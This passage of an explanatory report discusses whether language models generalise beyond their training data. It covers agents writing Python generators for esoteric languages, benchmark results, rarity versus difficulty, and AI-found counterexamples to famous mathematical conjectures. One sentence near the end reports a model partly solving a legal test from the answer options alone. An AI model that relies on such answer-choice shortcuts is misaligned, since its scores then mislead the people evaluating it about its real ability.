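| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | | |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. Without being told to, they wrote a Python program that generated the code, using named variables to keep track of the memory cells. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. The model then wrote a Python generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test.

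GPT-5.4 solved five of the 80 Brainfuck problems without tools and 79 with them. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators but allowed other tools, it solved 29. Running and correcting programs therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and generators account for a larger part.

Written advice to use a generator did not help weaker agents, but ready-made parts for one helped some of them. With a small library of Python functions that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Kimi K2.5, an open model, averaged 11.3% across the four languages without such help.

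A generator has to follow the rules of the new language and can produce correct programs for many kinds of problems, so it is not a shortcut. These agents generalised if the task is to deliver a working program, but they solved little more than a third of the problems when writing Brainfuck by hand.

Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) is a test in which copying known solutions would not have been enough. TIS-100 is a puzzle game with its own small programming language, and players have competed for a decade to write the shortest and fastest programs. Sixteen models received the game's manual but not the players' leaderboard. On 18 of 55 puzzles, they found 133 combinations of speed and size that improved on the known trade-offs, including three outright speed records. Players then improved on most of these programs within days.

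### Rarity and difficulty

A model may score low in a rare programming language because the language is rare or because it is hard to use. Sharma and Chopra argue that rarity is the main cause, since models can solve olympiad mathematics problems and so do not fail at everything difficult. But those problems are difficult in a different way, and a model that can find a clever proof might still lose track of which memory cell a Brainfuck program is pointing at.

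The agent results show that difficulty matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 solved 50 more Brainfuck problems when a Python generator handled the bookkeeping, although the language was just as rare. Scores also do not follow rarity closely across languages. Whitespace has more public projects than Befunge-98, but without tools, every model scored 0% on Whitespace, while GPT-5.4 scored 11.2% on Befunge-98.

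Rarity does seem to have an effect of its own. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages* describes a test of five models on 321 problems in two similar database languages, MySQL and Oracle SQL. One website for programming exercises has 15 times as many published solutions for MySQL as for Oracle SQL. All five models scored lower in Oracle SQL, by 9.7 to 18.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 95.6% in MySQL and 85.7% in Oracle SQL. These gaps are far smaller than the 89 points between Python and the best result in EsoLang-Bench. However, the two languages are not equally demanding in every detail, and some of the problems may have been in the training data.

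A controlled experiment would train a model on two invented languages of equal complexity, with much more text in one than in the other. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only such an experiment could establish the cause. Sharma and colleagues also avoid calling the languages out of distribution, because they cannot inspect the training data.

Scarce data is becoming less of an obstacle in more practical programming languages. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) reports that the company's latest models have improved at COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* describes a method that let GPT-5 improve its own skills in Idris, a little-used language.

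### Open mathematical problems

In 2026 AI systems answered questions whose answers nobody knew. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has almost 2n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make the number of pairs grow much faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

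The other was the Jacobian conjecture, which was that every polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how the map stretches small regions. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse takes (u, v) to (u − v², v).

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this one extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

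A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. Sharma and Chopra cite work in which a system based on Gemini examined 700 of Erdős's problems that a database listed as open. It dealt with 13, eight of them by finding a solution that had already been published. The unit distance and Jacobian problems are so famous that a published solution would very likely have been noticed. The OpenAI model also could not have solved the unit distance problem by repeating what it had read about it, because Erdős had conjectured the opposite of its result.

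Whether these results count as out-of-distribution generalisation depends on the definition:

- **By the wording of the question**, they don't. Both conjectures must occur in the training data many times, so the questions are familiar as strings, as probable text and by distance in meaning. Only the solutions were new.
- **By the combination of steps**, they probably do. The solutions presumably use known mathematics, but nobody had put it together to reach these results.
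- **By comparison with post-training data**, outsiders cannot tell. Developers may have trained the models on large numbers of proofs, which would make proving theorems a familiar kind of task.
- **By novelty to the developers**, they do. The developers could not have built in answers that they did not have, although they could prepare the models for mathematics in general.
- **By poor performance**, they don't, because the models succeeded.

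The results refute the claim that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data, but they do not show how often the models reason well. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a reliable check rejects every wrong proof. After 5,000 independent attempts, the system has a 99.3% chance of having found a correct proof. A user who asked the system once, without a check, would almost certainly get a wrong answer.

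Success in mathematics, such as a proof about points in a plane, also does not show how a model answers other kinds of question. An unsolved problem offers few cues to the answer, but a multiple-choice exam may contain many, as in the legal test that GPT-5.6 partly solved from the answer options alone. A model can have a sound method for one task and rely on a shortcut in another, or even in the same task when the shortcut usually works.
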